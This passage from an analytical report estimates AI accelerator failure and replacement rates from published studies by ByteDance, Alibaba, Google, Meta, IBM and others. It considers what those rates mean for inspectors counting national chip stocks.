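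In one case, a job hung while testing the model's abilities, and ByteRobust removed six machines. Engineers then stress-tested them for several days and found that two had defective GPU cores. If each machine had eight GPUs, ByteRobust removed 48 GPUs, of which perhaps only two were defective.

Removing machines in groups could greatly inflate a declared loss. The dense-model job had 15 group removals. If each took out eight machines of eight GPUs each, ByteDance removed 15 × 8 × 8 = 960 GPUs within three months, a tenth of the number in the job. If each group had one or two faulty machines with one bad GPU each, only 15 to 30 of the 960 were defective (all calculated). An operator could truthfully report that it had removed 960 GPUs after failures, so an inspector would need the later test results to know how many were defective.

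### An estimate from the number of spares

ByteDance keeps spare machines ready to replace failed ones quickly. Wan and colleagues explain how the company chooses how many spares to keep, which lets us infer a failure rate from their figures, though ByteDance did not publish that rate itself.

They assume that each machine has the same probability p of failing on a given day and that machines fail independently. The number of failures in a day then follows a binomial distribution, and ByteDance provides enough spares to cover 99% of days. By this rule it keeps:

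- 2 spares for 128 machines
- 2 spares for 256 machines
- 3 spares for 512 machines
- 4 spares for 1,024 machines

Only values of p between about 0.117% and 0.125% produce all four numbers. For example, 1,024 machines with p = 0.12% would average 1.2 failures a day. Three spares would be enough on 96.4% of days and four on 99.2%, so the rule gives four.

A daily rate of 0.12% means 43.8 failures per 100 machine-years (0.12 × 365). Each machine in this example had 16 Nvidia L20 GPUs, so the rate is 2.7% per GPU-year (43.8 ÷ 16).

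The dense-model job ran on 1,200 machines for about 91 days and had 128 machine removals after clear errors, or 0.117% per machine per day (128 ÷ 109,200). This is almost exactly the rate inferred from the spares, which suggests that a "failure" in ByteDance's formula is roughly a machine removal.

However, the machines in that job had eight GPUs, not 16. Wan and colleagues say only that they estimated the daily rate from historical data. If those data came from machines with eight GPUs, 0.12% a day is 5.5% per GPU-year, twice the first estimate. The rate per machine is therefore much better supported than the rate per GPU.

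### Which parts fail?

An earlier ByteDance paper has a more useful breakdown of causes. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, describe a tool that finds a faulty machine by comparing its monitoring data with that of the other machines in the job, which should look much the same. They reviewed seven months of faults:

| Fault | Share of faults |
| --- | --- |
| Memory error found by the check bits (ECC error) | 38.9% |
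| CUDA execution error | 14.6% |
| GPU execution error | 7.7% |
| Slow PCIe connection inside the machine | 6.6% |
| Machine unreachable | 6.0% |
| Network card missing | 5.7% |
| File storage error | 5.7% |
| GPU missing ("card drop") | 2.0% |
| NVLink error, in the links between GPUs | 1.7% |
| Optical cable error | 0.9% |
| Others | 10.3% |

Memory errors are 38.9% of these faults but only 0.3% of ByteRobust's incidents, partly because ByteRobust's total includes things like full disks and planned code changes. The difference does not mean that GPU memory became a hundred times more reliable in two years.

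The labels probably differ as well. In the earlier data, memory errors outnumber missing GPUs by 19 to 1, but in ByteRobust's log the ratio is 2.5 to 1 (188 to 76). Including other kinds of incidents wouldn't change that ratio, so ByteRobust may record many memory errors as CUDA errors.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares these shares with 17 failures on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs over 55 days. Five were NVLink errors and only two were memory errors. Seventeen failures are too few to rank the types of fault, and Lablup adds that the two clusters used different monitoring methods.

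Deng and colleagues also say that training tasks average two faults a day, but their tasks range from four machines to more than 1,000. Two faults a day would be a fault rate of 7.3% per GPU-year on 10,000 GPUs and 73% on 1,000 (calculated). In the data they used to test the tool, 70% of tasks had no more than five faults in their lifetime, so the average probably reflects the largest tasks.

When the tool flags a machine, ByteDance blocks and replaces it. In tests, about one alert in ten was wrong (precision was 0.904). The system replaces machines too quickly for engineers to verify every case, so ByteDance did not always know whether a machine it had removed was broken. Deng and colleagues could therefore use only the 150 faults for which someone had confirmed the faulty machine by hand.

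### A new Alibaba cluster

Alibaba's most useful figures come from *Enhancing Large-Scale AI Training Efficiency* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a fault-detection and networking system called C4. One of the company's largest jobs used 4,096 GPUs in a newly installed cluster and crashed 40 times in a month. The job ran for about 341 GPU-years (4,096 ÷ 12), which gives a calculated crash rate of 11.7% per GPU-year. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

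| Cause | Crashes | Rate per GPU-year (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU memory or NVLink error | 11 | 3.2% |
| CUDA error | 5 | 1.5% |
| No acknowledgement from another machine | 11 | 3.2% |
| Timeout in the GPU communication library | 8 | 2.3% |
| Other network errors | 5 | 1.5% |

Alibaba attributes only the crashes in the first two rows to GPUs. Together they total 16 crashes, or 4.7% per GPU-year, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 7.6%.

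The 19 crashes in the next two rows are harder to classify because a machine can stop responding when either its GPU or the network fails. Dong and colleagues traced 15 of the 19 to a particular machine or device. If GPUs caused all 15, the GPU rate would be 9.1% (31 ÷ 341). The software reported 35 of the 40 crashes as an "NCCL error", a failure in Nvidia's communication library, so they looked the same to the people running the job.

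Alibaba has also worked extensively on network failures, which do not count towards attrition. It designed its HPN network for AI training, partly because a network fault can easily stop a job. In the clusters that Dong and colleagues describe, each network card connects to two switches, so a job can often survive a broken link.

A rate measured in a cluster's first month may not last. In a separate job on 2,400 GPUs, errors became 3.3 times less frequent between June and December 2023 (3.2 times for GPU-related errors), after Alibaba identified and "enhanced" the most vulnerable components. If the new cluster improved as much, its crash rate would fall from 11.7% to 3.5% per GPU-year (11.7 ÷ 3.33).

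Dong and colleagues mention better cooling as one way to reduce failures. If Alibaba also replaced weak GPUs, the fall in errors could hide a rise in removals, as with the GPUs that Meta isolated.

Alibaba also keeps eight spare machines for every 128, compared with ByteDance's two. At ByteDance's failure rate of 0.12% a day, eight spares would cover about three weeks of failures without any repairs, again with 99% confidence (calculated). Alibaba may keep more spares because it repairs machines more slowly or is more cautious, not because its hardware fails more often, so the size of a spare pool is evidence of a failure rate only when the operator explains how it chose the size.

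### Severe failures that all get repaired

*Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), a second Alibaba paper, reports that a typical set of 128 GPUs on Alibaba's cloud has one to seven failures a week. That is 41% to 285% per GPU-year (52.1 ÷ 128 and 365 ÷ 128, calculated), or three to 24 times the rate in the C4 paper. These failures include software errors, and cloud customers' code varies in quality, but the paper does not give enough detail to explain the difference.

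He and colleagues also use an eight-week failure log with ten severe failures and 33 others. They replay it on a cluster of 128 GPUs to test Unicron, their system for recovering from failures. If the log describes a cluster of that size, the rate of severe failures alone is 51% per GPU-year (10 failures ÷ 19.6 GPU-years, calculated). Severe failures include memory errors, NVLink errors, driver errors and lost connections, and Unicron responds to each by isolating the machine.

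A "severe" failure is not necessarily permanent. The replay assumes that every isolated machine returns to service after a random period of one to seven days. This is not a record of actual repairs, but it shows how the same log can contain a severe failure rate of 51% and no permanently lost GPUs.

Operators also respond differently to the same fault. Unicron isolates a machine after a memory error, whereas Lablup restarts only the program if the GPU has contained the error. With identical hardware, Unicron's policy would remove more machines.

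He et al. are unclear about how often a restart is enough. They write that 73% of errors are transient and can usually be fixed by restarting, and that hardware faults require removing a node "in 37% of cases". If both are shares of all errors, they add up to 110%. The 37% may be a misprint for 27%, which would be close to the share of severe failures in the eight-week log (10 of 43, or 23%). It could also mean 37% of the hardware faults alone, in which case about 10% of all errors required removing a node (0.27 × 0.37).

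### Chinese-made accelerators

The ByteDance and Alibaba rates above come from Nvidia GPUs. None of these papers gives a failure rate for Huawei's Ascend chips or any other Chinese-made accelerator. An inspector in China who applied the Nvidia rates to Ascend chips would be assuming that they fail as often as Nvidia's, despite having a different designer, memory and manufacturing process. To test that assumption, the inspector would need the operators' repair records for the Ascend chips.

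## What has Google published about TPU failures?

Google runs most of its TPUs in its own data centres and manages their repair. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful failure figure Google has published, which is that 0.08% of TPU machines fail on an average day. That works out to 7.3% per TPU-year (calculated), but it includes failures caused by the CPU or other parts. For newer TPUs, Google has published availability figures, which are even less useful for estimating how many chips failed.

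### About 300 machine failures a year

Zu and colleagues describe the TPU v4, which Google has run since 2020 in "pods" of 4,096 chips. Each machine has four TPUs and a CPU host that controls them. Sixteen machines fill a rack and form a "cube" of 64 TPUs, and 64 cubes make a pod. The cubes connect through 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light between fibres.

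| Component | Number in a pod | Share failing each day | Failures per pod per year (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU machines | 1,024 | 0.08% | 299 |
| Cables between chips | 6,144 | 0.005% | 112 |
| Optical switches | 48 | 0.04% | 7 |

The daily shares are averages from two years of operation. The cable row assumes that Google's figure refers to the 6,144 optical links.

To annualise the machine figure:

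0.08% × 365 = 29.2% per machine-year

29.2% ÷ 4 = 7.3% per TPU-year

The 0.08% is rounded from a value between 0.075% and 0.085%, which alone leaves a range of 6.8% to 7.8%. Google doesn't say how many pods it averaged, but even one pod would have had about 600 machine failures in 8,192 TPU-years. That gives a 95% interval of 6.7% to 7.9% if failures were independent.

The bigger uncertainty is which parts failed, because Zu and colleagues do not break the failures down by part. Google would have lost 7.3% of its TPUs a year if every failure had destroyed one TPU, 29.2% if every failure had destroyed all four TPUs in a machine, and none if the CPU host had always been at fault.

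### From fault to repair

Suppose a job is running on eight cubes, or 512 TPUs, and one TPU starts to malfunction. A monitoring program called healthd runs on each machine and continuously checks its four TPUs, their connections to the CPU and their links to other TPUs. When healthd finds a severe symptom, it alerts Borg, the software that assigns Google's machines to jobs. Borg marks the machine as unavailable and notifies the job, which saves a checkpoint if it can and then stops.

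The job needs complete cubes, so one bad TPU also takes 63 others out of the job. Borg picks a healthy cube from anywhere in the pod, and a program called Pod Manager turns the mirrors in the optical switches to connect the new cube in place of the old one. Every machine then runs a short test job and compares its hardware readings with set limits. If a machine fails the test, Borg tries different cubes. Otherwise, training resumes from the last checkpoint.

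Meanwhile, the faulty machine goes to repair, which combines automatic diagnosis with a technician's help where necessary. It must pass an automated quality check before it rejoins the pod. As with Meta's repairs, it may come back with different chips.

Cable and switch failures take fewer TPUs out of use. Google can repair a link while the TPUs at either end keep working on jobs that don't need it. Each switch connects to all 64 cubes, so a switch failure affects every cube, but the system can route data around the missing links. In nine workloads that Google measured, this rerouting slowed training by 0.5% to 8.6%. Users of 95% of jobs accept the slowdown so that their jobs can continue.

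Zu and colleagues report that this system gives the pods 99.98% availability and that hardware outages affect about 1% of jobs. The remaining 0.02% is not the share of TPUs that failed, because a pod can have 300 machine failures a year and still be almost always available if it has enough healthy cubes to replace the affected ones.

### Why Google counts machines

If a machine's CPU or one of its TPUs fails, the scheduler can't run a job on that machine. In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) identify the CPU host as the main threat to availability. They designed the pod to cope with hosts that are unavailable between 0.1% and 1.0% of the time.

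Small differences in host availability have a large effect on jobs that need many hosts. A job on 1,024 TPUs needs 256 hosts at once. If each host is available 99.9% of the time, a fixed set of 256 is fully available 77% of the time (calculated as 0.999^256). At 99.0% availability per host, that falls to 8%. Optical switches avoid most of this problem because they let the job use any 16 healthy cubes.

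A pod's effective throughput, or "goodput", can also fall by much more than the share of its hardware that is broken. Jouppi and colleagues calculate goodput for a pod running only 1,024-chip jobs. Even with optical switches, it is 75% when hosts are available 99.0% or 99.5% of the time. Four such jobs would fill the pod and leave no spares, so Google can count on running only three. Most of the other 25% is idle capacity rather than broken TPUs, since at least 99% of the hosts are working.

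If 0.08% of host machines fail each day and 0.1% to 1.0% are unavailable at any moment, the average outage lasts roughly 1.25 to 12.5 days (0.1 ÷ 0.08 and 1.0 ÷ 0.08, calculated). Planned maintenance also makes machines unavailable, so the average repair is probably shorter. Google evidently returns most failed machines to service or replaces them, but these figures do not show which.

### Time lost while training Gemini

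In its reports on the Gemini language models, Google measures failures by the training time lost. *Gemini* (2023) describes a model trained on TPU v4 pods in several data centres. Google kept a few cubes in each pod as spares and held extra copies of the model's state in memory, so that after a hardware failure the job could restart from an intact copy instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. Goodput, which Google defines as the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps, rose from 85% to 97% for the largest job. Google attributes the gain to faster recovery, so it isn't evidence that TPUs failed less often.

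*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted training multiple times an hour on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each. The system dropped the affected "slice", a group of connected TPUs, and resumed training on the others after tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines would have taken ten minutes or more. Training then ran at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovered.

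The TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. These reconfigurations took up about half of the rest, which is 3.3% of the run, or 119 seconds an hour. If each one took 20 to 60 seconds, there were about two to six an hour (calculated), which fits Google's description.

That would be roughly 17,500 to 52,600 interruptions a year, but Google did not publish the number of TPUs in the run. With 50,000 TPUs the rate would be 35% to 105% per TPU-year, and with 200,000 it would be 9% to 26%. An unknown number of these interruptions came from hosts and network parts.

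*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of 97% for the TPU v4 run and 93% for the TPU v5p run. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 93% includes all computation, and about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks made while engineers were debugging the model. Without those steps, it would be 89% (calculated as 0.934 × 0.955). Neither the 93% nor the 89% shows that the newer chips were less reliable, because the later run was larger and the debugging concerned the model.

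### What Google says about newer TPUs

A pod of Ironwood, the TPU generation Google introduced in 2025, has 9,216 chips arranged in 144 cubes. Vasudev and Pichika (2026) write in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* that a customer can expect at least 130 fully working cubes for 95% of a month, or at least 125 for 99% of it.

The 14 missing cubes contain 896 TPUs, or 10% of the pod, but not all of those TPUs are lost. Google classifies a whole cube as unhealthy if a single chip or link fails, and customers can still use the rest of that cube for smaller jobs.

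Vasudev and Pichika model the cubes as independent, each with the same chance of being healthy. For the 95% figure to be exactly 130, each cube must be healthy between 93.5% and 94.0% of the time (calculated from the binomial distribution), so about nine cubes are unhealthy on average. If each of those has one faulty part, the pod has nine faults among 9,216 TPUs, or about one per thousand TPUs, and some of those faults will be in links or hosts.

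The same calculation suggests that each Ironwood machine is unavailable about 0.4% of the time (1 − 0.94^(1/16)), which is within the range Google gave for TPU v4 hosts. However, with these values the model gives 127 or 128 cubes at 99%, while Google's figure is 125. Google may have added a safety margin, perhaps because one fault can disable several cubes at once.

Google's figures for its other recent TPUs are less informative. Jouppi and colleagues leave TPU v6, also called Trillium, out of their comparison because Google designed it mainly for running trained models. For the newer TPU 8t, Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives goodput of over 97% as a design target, not a measurement.

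In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers test a training method that keeps working through frequent failures. Their simulations assume that each chip causes one interruption a year (100% per chip-year), about 14 times the TPU v4 machine failure rate. With 2.4 million chips, an interruption would occur every 13 seconds. Under these conditions, training as a single group has a goodput of 40%, even if it can drop failed slices, while dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raises goodput to 86%.

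The researchers chose the number of chips arbitrarily and do not present the interruption rate as a measurement. As in Alibaba's test of Unicron, all the failed hardware later returns to service.

### Are TPUs more reliable than GPUs?

Google had 0.8 failures per 1,000 machines per day. Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of these to hardware, or 1.8 per 1,000 servers per day. Google's machines therefore seem to fail less than half as often, but each has only four accelerators, compared with eight in each of Meta's servers.

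| | Google, TPU v4 | Meta, about 32,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware events per 1,000 machines per day | 0.8 | 1.8 (calculated) |
| Accelerators per machine | 4 | 8 |
| Rate per accelerator-year (calculated) | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| What the count covers | Machine failures | Interruptions of one job |

Most of the difference disappears when the rates are calculated per accelerator. Meta's figure also includes network hardware failures. Adding the cable and switch failures in a TPU v4 pod raises Google's rate to 10.2% (418 ÷ 4,096, calculated), slightly above Meta's. The two companies count different events, so the comparison can't show which accelerator is more reliable. For instance, Google's count can include machines that fail while idle, which Meta's excludes.

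Cooling might also affect the failure rates. Google has used only liquid cooling for its training TPUs since 2018, while other companies' accelerators generally come in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. Google Cloud reports about 99.999% uptime for its liquid cooling across its fleet since 2020, but that figure doesn't measure how long the chips lasted. Isolating the effect of liquid cooling would require comparing it with air cooling on the same chip.

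Optical parts complicate the comparison further, because their failures could idle TPUs that still work. Ryohei Urata of Google, quoted in Converge Digest, warns against saving power with optics that fail more often, since the failures could leave a thousand TPUs idle.

### Who would know that a TPU had died?

Google's own repair records are the main evidence of whether a TPU failed. Google has no outside vendor to return most TPUs to, so a second company usually can't confirm those records. By contrast, when an operator returns a failed Nvidia GPU to its vendor, both companies have a record of the return, and an inspector can compare the two.

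Zu and colleagues describe a Google database that lists each pod's racks, machines, trays, chips and cables, and that both Borg and Pod Manager use. The database describes the hardware that should be in the pod, so it may not show whether a technician has swapped one TPU for another. An inspector would also need the repair history, with the serial number of each TPU removed from a machine, the diagnosis and the result of the repair. Jouppi and colleagues write that Google removes defective Ironwood units from production and later repairs them, but they don't say how many repairs fail.

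Google has begun selling TPUs for use in customers' own data centres, though it still keeps most for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By the third quarter of 2026, sales of TPU systems were contributing meaningfully to Google Cloud's revenue growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Meta is one of the new users (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).

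These sales create a second set of records, but they could also lead to miscounts. If Meta returned a failed TPU and Google repaired it and installed it in one of its own pods, Meta would record a loss and Google an addition. An inspector with only Meta's records would count the chip as attrition, but he could see that the country still had it if he also had Google's records and the chip's serial number.

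## How many failures end with the accelerator being replaced?

Very few failures lead to a GPU being replaced at Delta, an academic supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 16,642 critical GPU errors there and only six GPU replacements. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, with wide margins of error because the counts are so small. Meta, IBM and Lablup have published less complete figures. Some of the replaced GPUs may have been repaired and returned to service.

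### From restart to scrapping

After a GPU error, operators usually restart the program first. If that doesn't help, they reset the GPU or reboot its server. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, a guide for operators, bases the remedy on an error code called an XID, which the GPU's driver records. Code 45 means only that some other fault has affected the program, so the operator doesn't need to act on it. Code 48 means that two bits of memory have flipped. If the GPU then logs a row remapping, or a failed attempt at one, the operator lets the server's other work finish and then resets the GPU. If it logs neither, the operator runs Nvidia's diagnostic software.

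At Delta, engineers stop sending jobs to the affected server, wait for its current jobs to end, reboot it and run a health check. They return the server to use if it passes, and otherwise keep it out of use until they have tested the GPU further and, if necessary, replaced it.

Before accepting a return, Nvidia wants evidence that the fault is in the GPU, not the server. Its *RMA Process* (2023) (short for return merchandise authorisation) tells operators to take the card out and refit it, try a known good card in its place, and test the suspect card in a different server. Nvidia also asks for two log files, one from the diagnostic software. A genuine return should therefore leave records that an inspector could ask to see, although a dishonest operator could copy old logs.

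The table follows one GPU through these steps. "Operator's stock" includes spares and broken units in storage.

| Event | Operator's stock | Country's stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart, reset or reboot | No change | No change |
| Removal to storage, with a spare fitted | No change | No change |
| Return to a vendor in the same country | Down one | No change |
| Return to a vendor abroad | Down one | Down one, as an export |
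| Arrival of the vendor's replacement | Up one | Up one if it comes from abroad |
| Vendor repairs the old GPU and sells it | No change | Up one if it comes back from abroad |
| Scrapping by the operator | Down one | Down one |

Returned GPUs can be counted twice. Suppose an operator sends 100 failed GPUs to a vendor abroad and receives 100 replacements. In the material balance, exports (X) and additions (A) both rise by 100, and the country has as many chips as before. If the operator also lists the 100 failed GPUs as attrition (L), the books will show 100 chips too few. The government could then hide 100 working chips without creating a discrepancy.

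### Six replacements at Delta

Cui and colleagues used error logs, job records and replacement counts from Delta, which serves researchers at universities across the United States. Another version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), gives the same figures.

| | A100 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Exposure (calculated) | 1,098.5 GPU-years | 243.2 GPU-years |
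| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Critical errors per GPU-year (calculated) | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacement rate per GPU-year (calculated) | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% Poisson interval (calculated) | 0.10% to 0.93% | 0.10% to 2.97% |

The A100s' exposure is 448 × 895 ÷ 365 = 1,098.5 GPU-years, which gives an annual rate of 4 ÷ 1,098.5 = 0.36%. The H100s' exposure is 608 × 146 ÷ 365 = 243.2 GPU-years, which gives an annual rate of 2 ÷ 243.2 = 0.82%.

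Avellar and Grunewald's figure of about 0.45% a year matches the rate for the two groups combined (6 ÷ 1,342). The A100s, the older chips, account for 82% of the combined exposure, so the figure mostly reflects their rate.

These counts are too small to show that Delta replaced H100s at a higher rate than A100s. If the true rates were equal, there would still be about a 30% chance that two or more of the six replaced GPUs were H100s (calculated).

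The six also leave out an unknown number of early replacements. Engineers replaced hardware and fixed software during extensive testing of Delta before the observation period. Any GPUs they discarded then would count as losses in a national balance.

Most of the errors had little to do with dying chips:

| Type of error | A100 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory management unit, which translates memory addresses | 8,863 | 1,737 |
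| GPU system processor, a helper chip that runs driver tasks | 3,857 | 3 |
| NVLink, the links between GPUs | 1,922 | 0 |
| Link to the power-management unit | 77 | 0 |
| Memory errors, remapping and containment | 92 | 81 |
| GPU no longer reachable ("fallen off the bus") | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 14,821 | 1,821 |

Memory management unit errors make up 60% of the errors on A100s and 95% of those on H100s. A bug in a user's program can cause them by making the program access a memory address that doesn't exist. Delta's engineers considered most of the NVLink errors harmless.

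The totals also include some memory faults more than once. The H100 entries add up to 1,821 only if each uncorrectable memory error appears once as an error and again as a successful or failed remapping. Containment adds more entries.

Delta's engineers replaced the four A100s because they would not boot, and the two H100s because of memory errors and failed remappings.

### The fate of 24 memory errors

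During the 146 days, the H100s had 24 memory errors that their check bits could not correct. Two bits had flipped at once in 17 cases, and single-bit errors had recurred at the same location in the other seven.

Nvidia GPUs since the A100 respond to such errors in two ways. *Error containment* limits the immediate damage. The driver ends the program that was using the faulty memory, leaves other programs running, and marks the surrounding page of memory as unusable. *Row remapping* replaces the faulty row with a spare one at the GPU's next reset. According to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*, the replacement lasts for the rest of the GPU's life. These GPUs allow up to 512 remappings, whereas older ones could retire only 64 pages of memory.

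Remapping succeeded for 16 of the 24 errors. When remapping fails, containment can still keep the GPU running without the faulty page. Cui and colleagues estimate that the two mechanisms together handled 92% of the errors, or 22 of 24 (95% interval 73% to 99%, calculated).

Recovery times can differ widely, even on the same server. In November 2024, a two-bit memory error on one H100 server ended a user's job, and the server was unavailable for 19 hours while engineers waited for other jobs to finish and then reset it. Less than six days later, a GPU in the same server had another memory error. This time the error was contained, and a reboot took two minutes.

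Cui and colleagues suggest that eight remappings failed because the GPUs had run out of spare rows. They point out that the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as Delta's A100s but the same limit of 512 remappings. However, all 608 H100s together logged only 16 successful remappings, so it is unlikely that any of them had reached the limit.

Nvidia's *RMA Policy* lists two more likely explanations. Remapping also fails if the GPU has already remapped eight rows with uncorrectable errors in the same bank (a section of the memory), or if it has already remapped the faulty row itself. A few faults close together can therefore trigger a failure while hundreds of remappings remain available elsewhere.

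A GPU with a failed remapping may still be useful, because nearly all its memory can be sound and containment may let it keep working. This matters for attrition because an operator could truthfully report such a GPU as failed, but if someone else then used it, the country would still have a working accelerator.

Replacement policy also affects the rate. Delta's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to remap, whereas Lablup writes that a single failure flag makes replacement necessary. Delta had eight failed remappings and replaced two GPUs, but Cui and colleagues do not say how many GPUs the failures affected. If only two were affected, Delta replaced both. If each failure was on a different GPU, Delta kept six of the eight in service, and Lablup's rule would have produced a replacement rate of 3.3% a year (8 ÷ 243.2), four times the rate Delta recorded.

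### How hard did Delta's GPUs work?

Delta's GPUs probably did lighter work than GPUs in a commercial training cluster. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, compared with above 99% for Lablup's GPUs during stable training. About 98% of Delta's jobs used four GPUs or fewer, and AI researchers shared the machine with researchers in fields such as biophysics and materials engineering. Liquid cooling kept Delta's GPUs at an average of 40°C or below.

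If replacements rose in proportion to use, fully used A100s would have a replacement rate of 0.71% (0.36 ÷ 0.51) and fully used H100s a rate of 2.0% (0.82 ÷ 0.41). Replacements may not rise in proportion to use, because some faults come from manufacturing defects or ageing while idle.

Job size may also affect when an operator removes a GPU. If a GPU fails once a month, someone running a one-GPU job can restart with little trouble, but in a 16,000-GPU job each failure interrupts the whole job, so the operator has more reason to remove the GPU. A large training cluster could therefore replace more GPUs than Delta even if its hardware were equally reliable.

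Delta's H100s also differ from those in most training clusters because each shares a module, called the GH200, with an Nvidia Grace CPU. Cui and colleagues think this tighter packaging may explain why the H100s had so few hardware errors outside their memory.

### Three times as many swaps

Kokolis and colleagues studied two A100 research clusters at Meta and found that operators swapped GPUs in the larger cluster at about three times the rate in the smaller one. They did not give an absolute rate.

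That is close to the ratio between the clusters' failure rates, 2.8 (6.50 ÷ 2.34), so a similar share of failures must have ended with a swap in both clusters. If Meta published that share for one cluster, an inspector could reasonably estimate the number of swaps in the other from its failure count. Applying the share to another company would be much riskier, because that company might use different tests and replace GPUs sooner or later than Meta does.

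If the smaller cluster had replaced GPUs at Delta's A100 rate of 0.36% a year (about 29 of 8,000 GPUs), the larger one would have replaced about 1.1% a year (about 175 of 16,000). The true rates could be several times higher or lower. Kokolis and colleagues do not report how many swapped GPUs worked again after repair.

### IBM's crashed hosts

IBM counts crashed servers, which it calls hosts. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes Vela, a cluster with eight A100s in each host. Over two years, about 2% of hosts crashed in an average month and as many as 5% in the worst month. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates this as 2–5% of nodes having hardware failures each month, which makes the worst month look like part of the normal range.

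An average of 2% of hosts crashing each month is equivalent to 24 crashes per 100 hosts per year, or 3.0 per 100 GPU-years with eight GPUs per host. The worst month's rate would be equivalent to 7.5 crashes per 100 GPU-years. All three annual figures are calculated from the monthly rates.

One of the main causes of crashes was failure of the baseboard, which holds all eight GPUs. Less often, the links between the GPUs failed. In either case, IBM removed the whole GPU system, and the vendor usually fixed or replaced it before it returned to the cluster. Faulty host memory modules also caused crashes, but IBM's staff could replace those fairly quickly.

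Lost GPUs are hard to count when a baseboard fails. If every crash led to the removal of eight GPUs, 24% of Vela's GPUs would leave the cluster each year, even though most of those removed might be healthy. If the vendor repaired every board and kept the original GPUs on it, none would be lost. IBM doesn't publish the serial numbers or repair results that would narrow this range.

The crash rate also leaves out some GPU failures. IBM puts "subtle" hardware failures, in which one or more GPUs can fail without crashing the host, in a separate category and gives no rate for them. The GPU replacement rate could therefore be higher or lower than the 2% monthly crash rate.

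The most common fault on Vela was a slowdown in the connections between GPUs and the rest of the host, and a reset fixed at least 95% of these cases without new hardware. Gershon and colleagues classify both these slowdowns and memory row remappings as software failures, whereas Cui and colleagues count row remappings as critical memory errors. Adding up "hardware failures" from different operators would mix these definitions.

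### A replacement without an error code

Lablup's study of 504 B200 GPUs describes a replacement that would not appear in most failure logs. One GPU remapped memory rows slowly at first, then a surge took the total past 200 within a week. The total reached 254 after about 55 days. All the remappings were for errors that the GPU had corrected itself, which Nvidia advises operators to ignore. The GPU never raised an XID error, but engineers replaced it on 17 November 2025 because its server could no longer detect it.

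Lablup's 17 failures in 55 days work out to 22.4% per GPU-year (calculated as 17 failures ÷ 75.9 GPU-years). Lablup does not give the total number of replacements. One replacement in that period would be a rate of 1.3% a year (95% interval 0.03% to 7.3%), and any others would raise the rate.

Cui and colleagues and Lablup give reasons for seven replacements. In five of them, the GPU would not boot or the server could not detect it. An inspector who verified replacements by looking for a matching error code might reject these honest reports.

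A severe error code also does not show that a GPU is dead. Lablup lists code 79, which means that a GPU has lost its connection to the bus, among the failures that a reboot can fix, but later recommends contacting vendor support for the same code. The ten failures that Lablup could trace through these codes occurred on seven servers, one of which failed three times in six weeks.

Servers that operators exclude from a large job may still run other jobs. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from its main training job. Engineers excluded one of the three because it trained too slowly, but ran smaller jobs on it the whole time it was excluded.

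The study also reports that nobody renewed the GPU software licences after hardware was replaced, so the affected servers could not rejoin the cluster and automatic restarts failed for hours. Lablup solved the problem with floating licences, which servers can share. Where a licence is tied to a particular machine or GPU, its renewal could give an inspector an independent record of a replacement.

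### "Fatal" failures that a reset can fix

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) classifies a failure as "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same hardware without a reset, repair or replacement. Examples include a contained memory error and a brief network fault that leaves programs stuck. The paper classifies all other failures as "fatal".

Under this definition, a failure is fatal even if the GPU works normally after a reset. Most of the 3,857 system-processor errors on Delta's A100s count as fatal, because over 99% of errors of this kind left the GPU needing a reset or reboot, but only four of Delta's A100s were replaced.

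Kim and colleagues designed their system, Leto, to reuse the hardware that survives a failure. It keeps the model's parameters in memory outside the training program and prepares a second program on the same GPUs to take over. Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based systems they tested. For a fatal failure, it falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

Kim and colleagues cite two figures to show how often failures leave the hardware operable. ByteDance resolved 22.7% of its failures by retrying, and a study of 256 GPUs, apparently Alibaba's paper on Unicron, reported 73%. The rest did not necessarily involve dead GPUs, because code changes fixed some of the remaining ByteDance failures and resets or repairs could have fixed others.

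### Is every "Faulty GPU" a dead chip?

Meta's Llama 3 run had 148 "Faulty GPU" interruptions in 2,424 GPU-years, but this count is not a reliable measure of permanent GPU losses. If each interruption had meant one dead chip, the loss rate would be 6.1% a year, which is 17 times Delta's replacement rate for A100s and seven times its rate for H100s.

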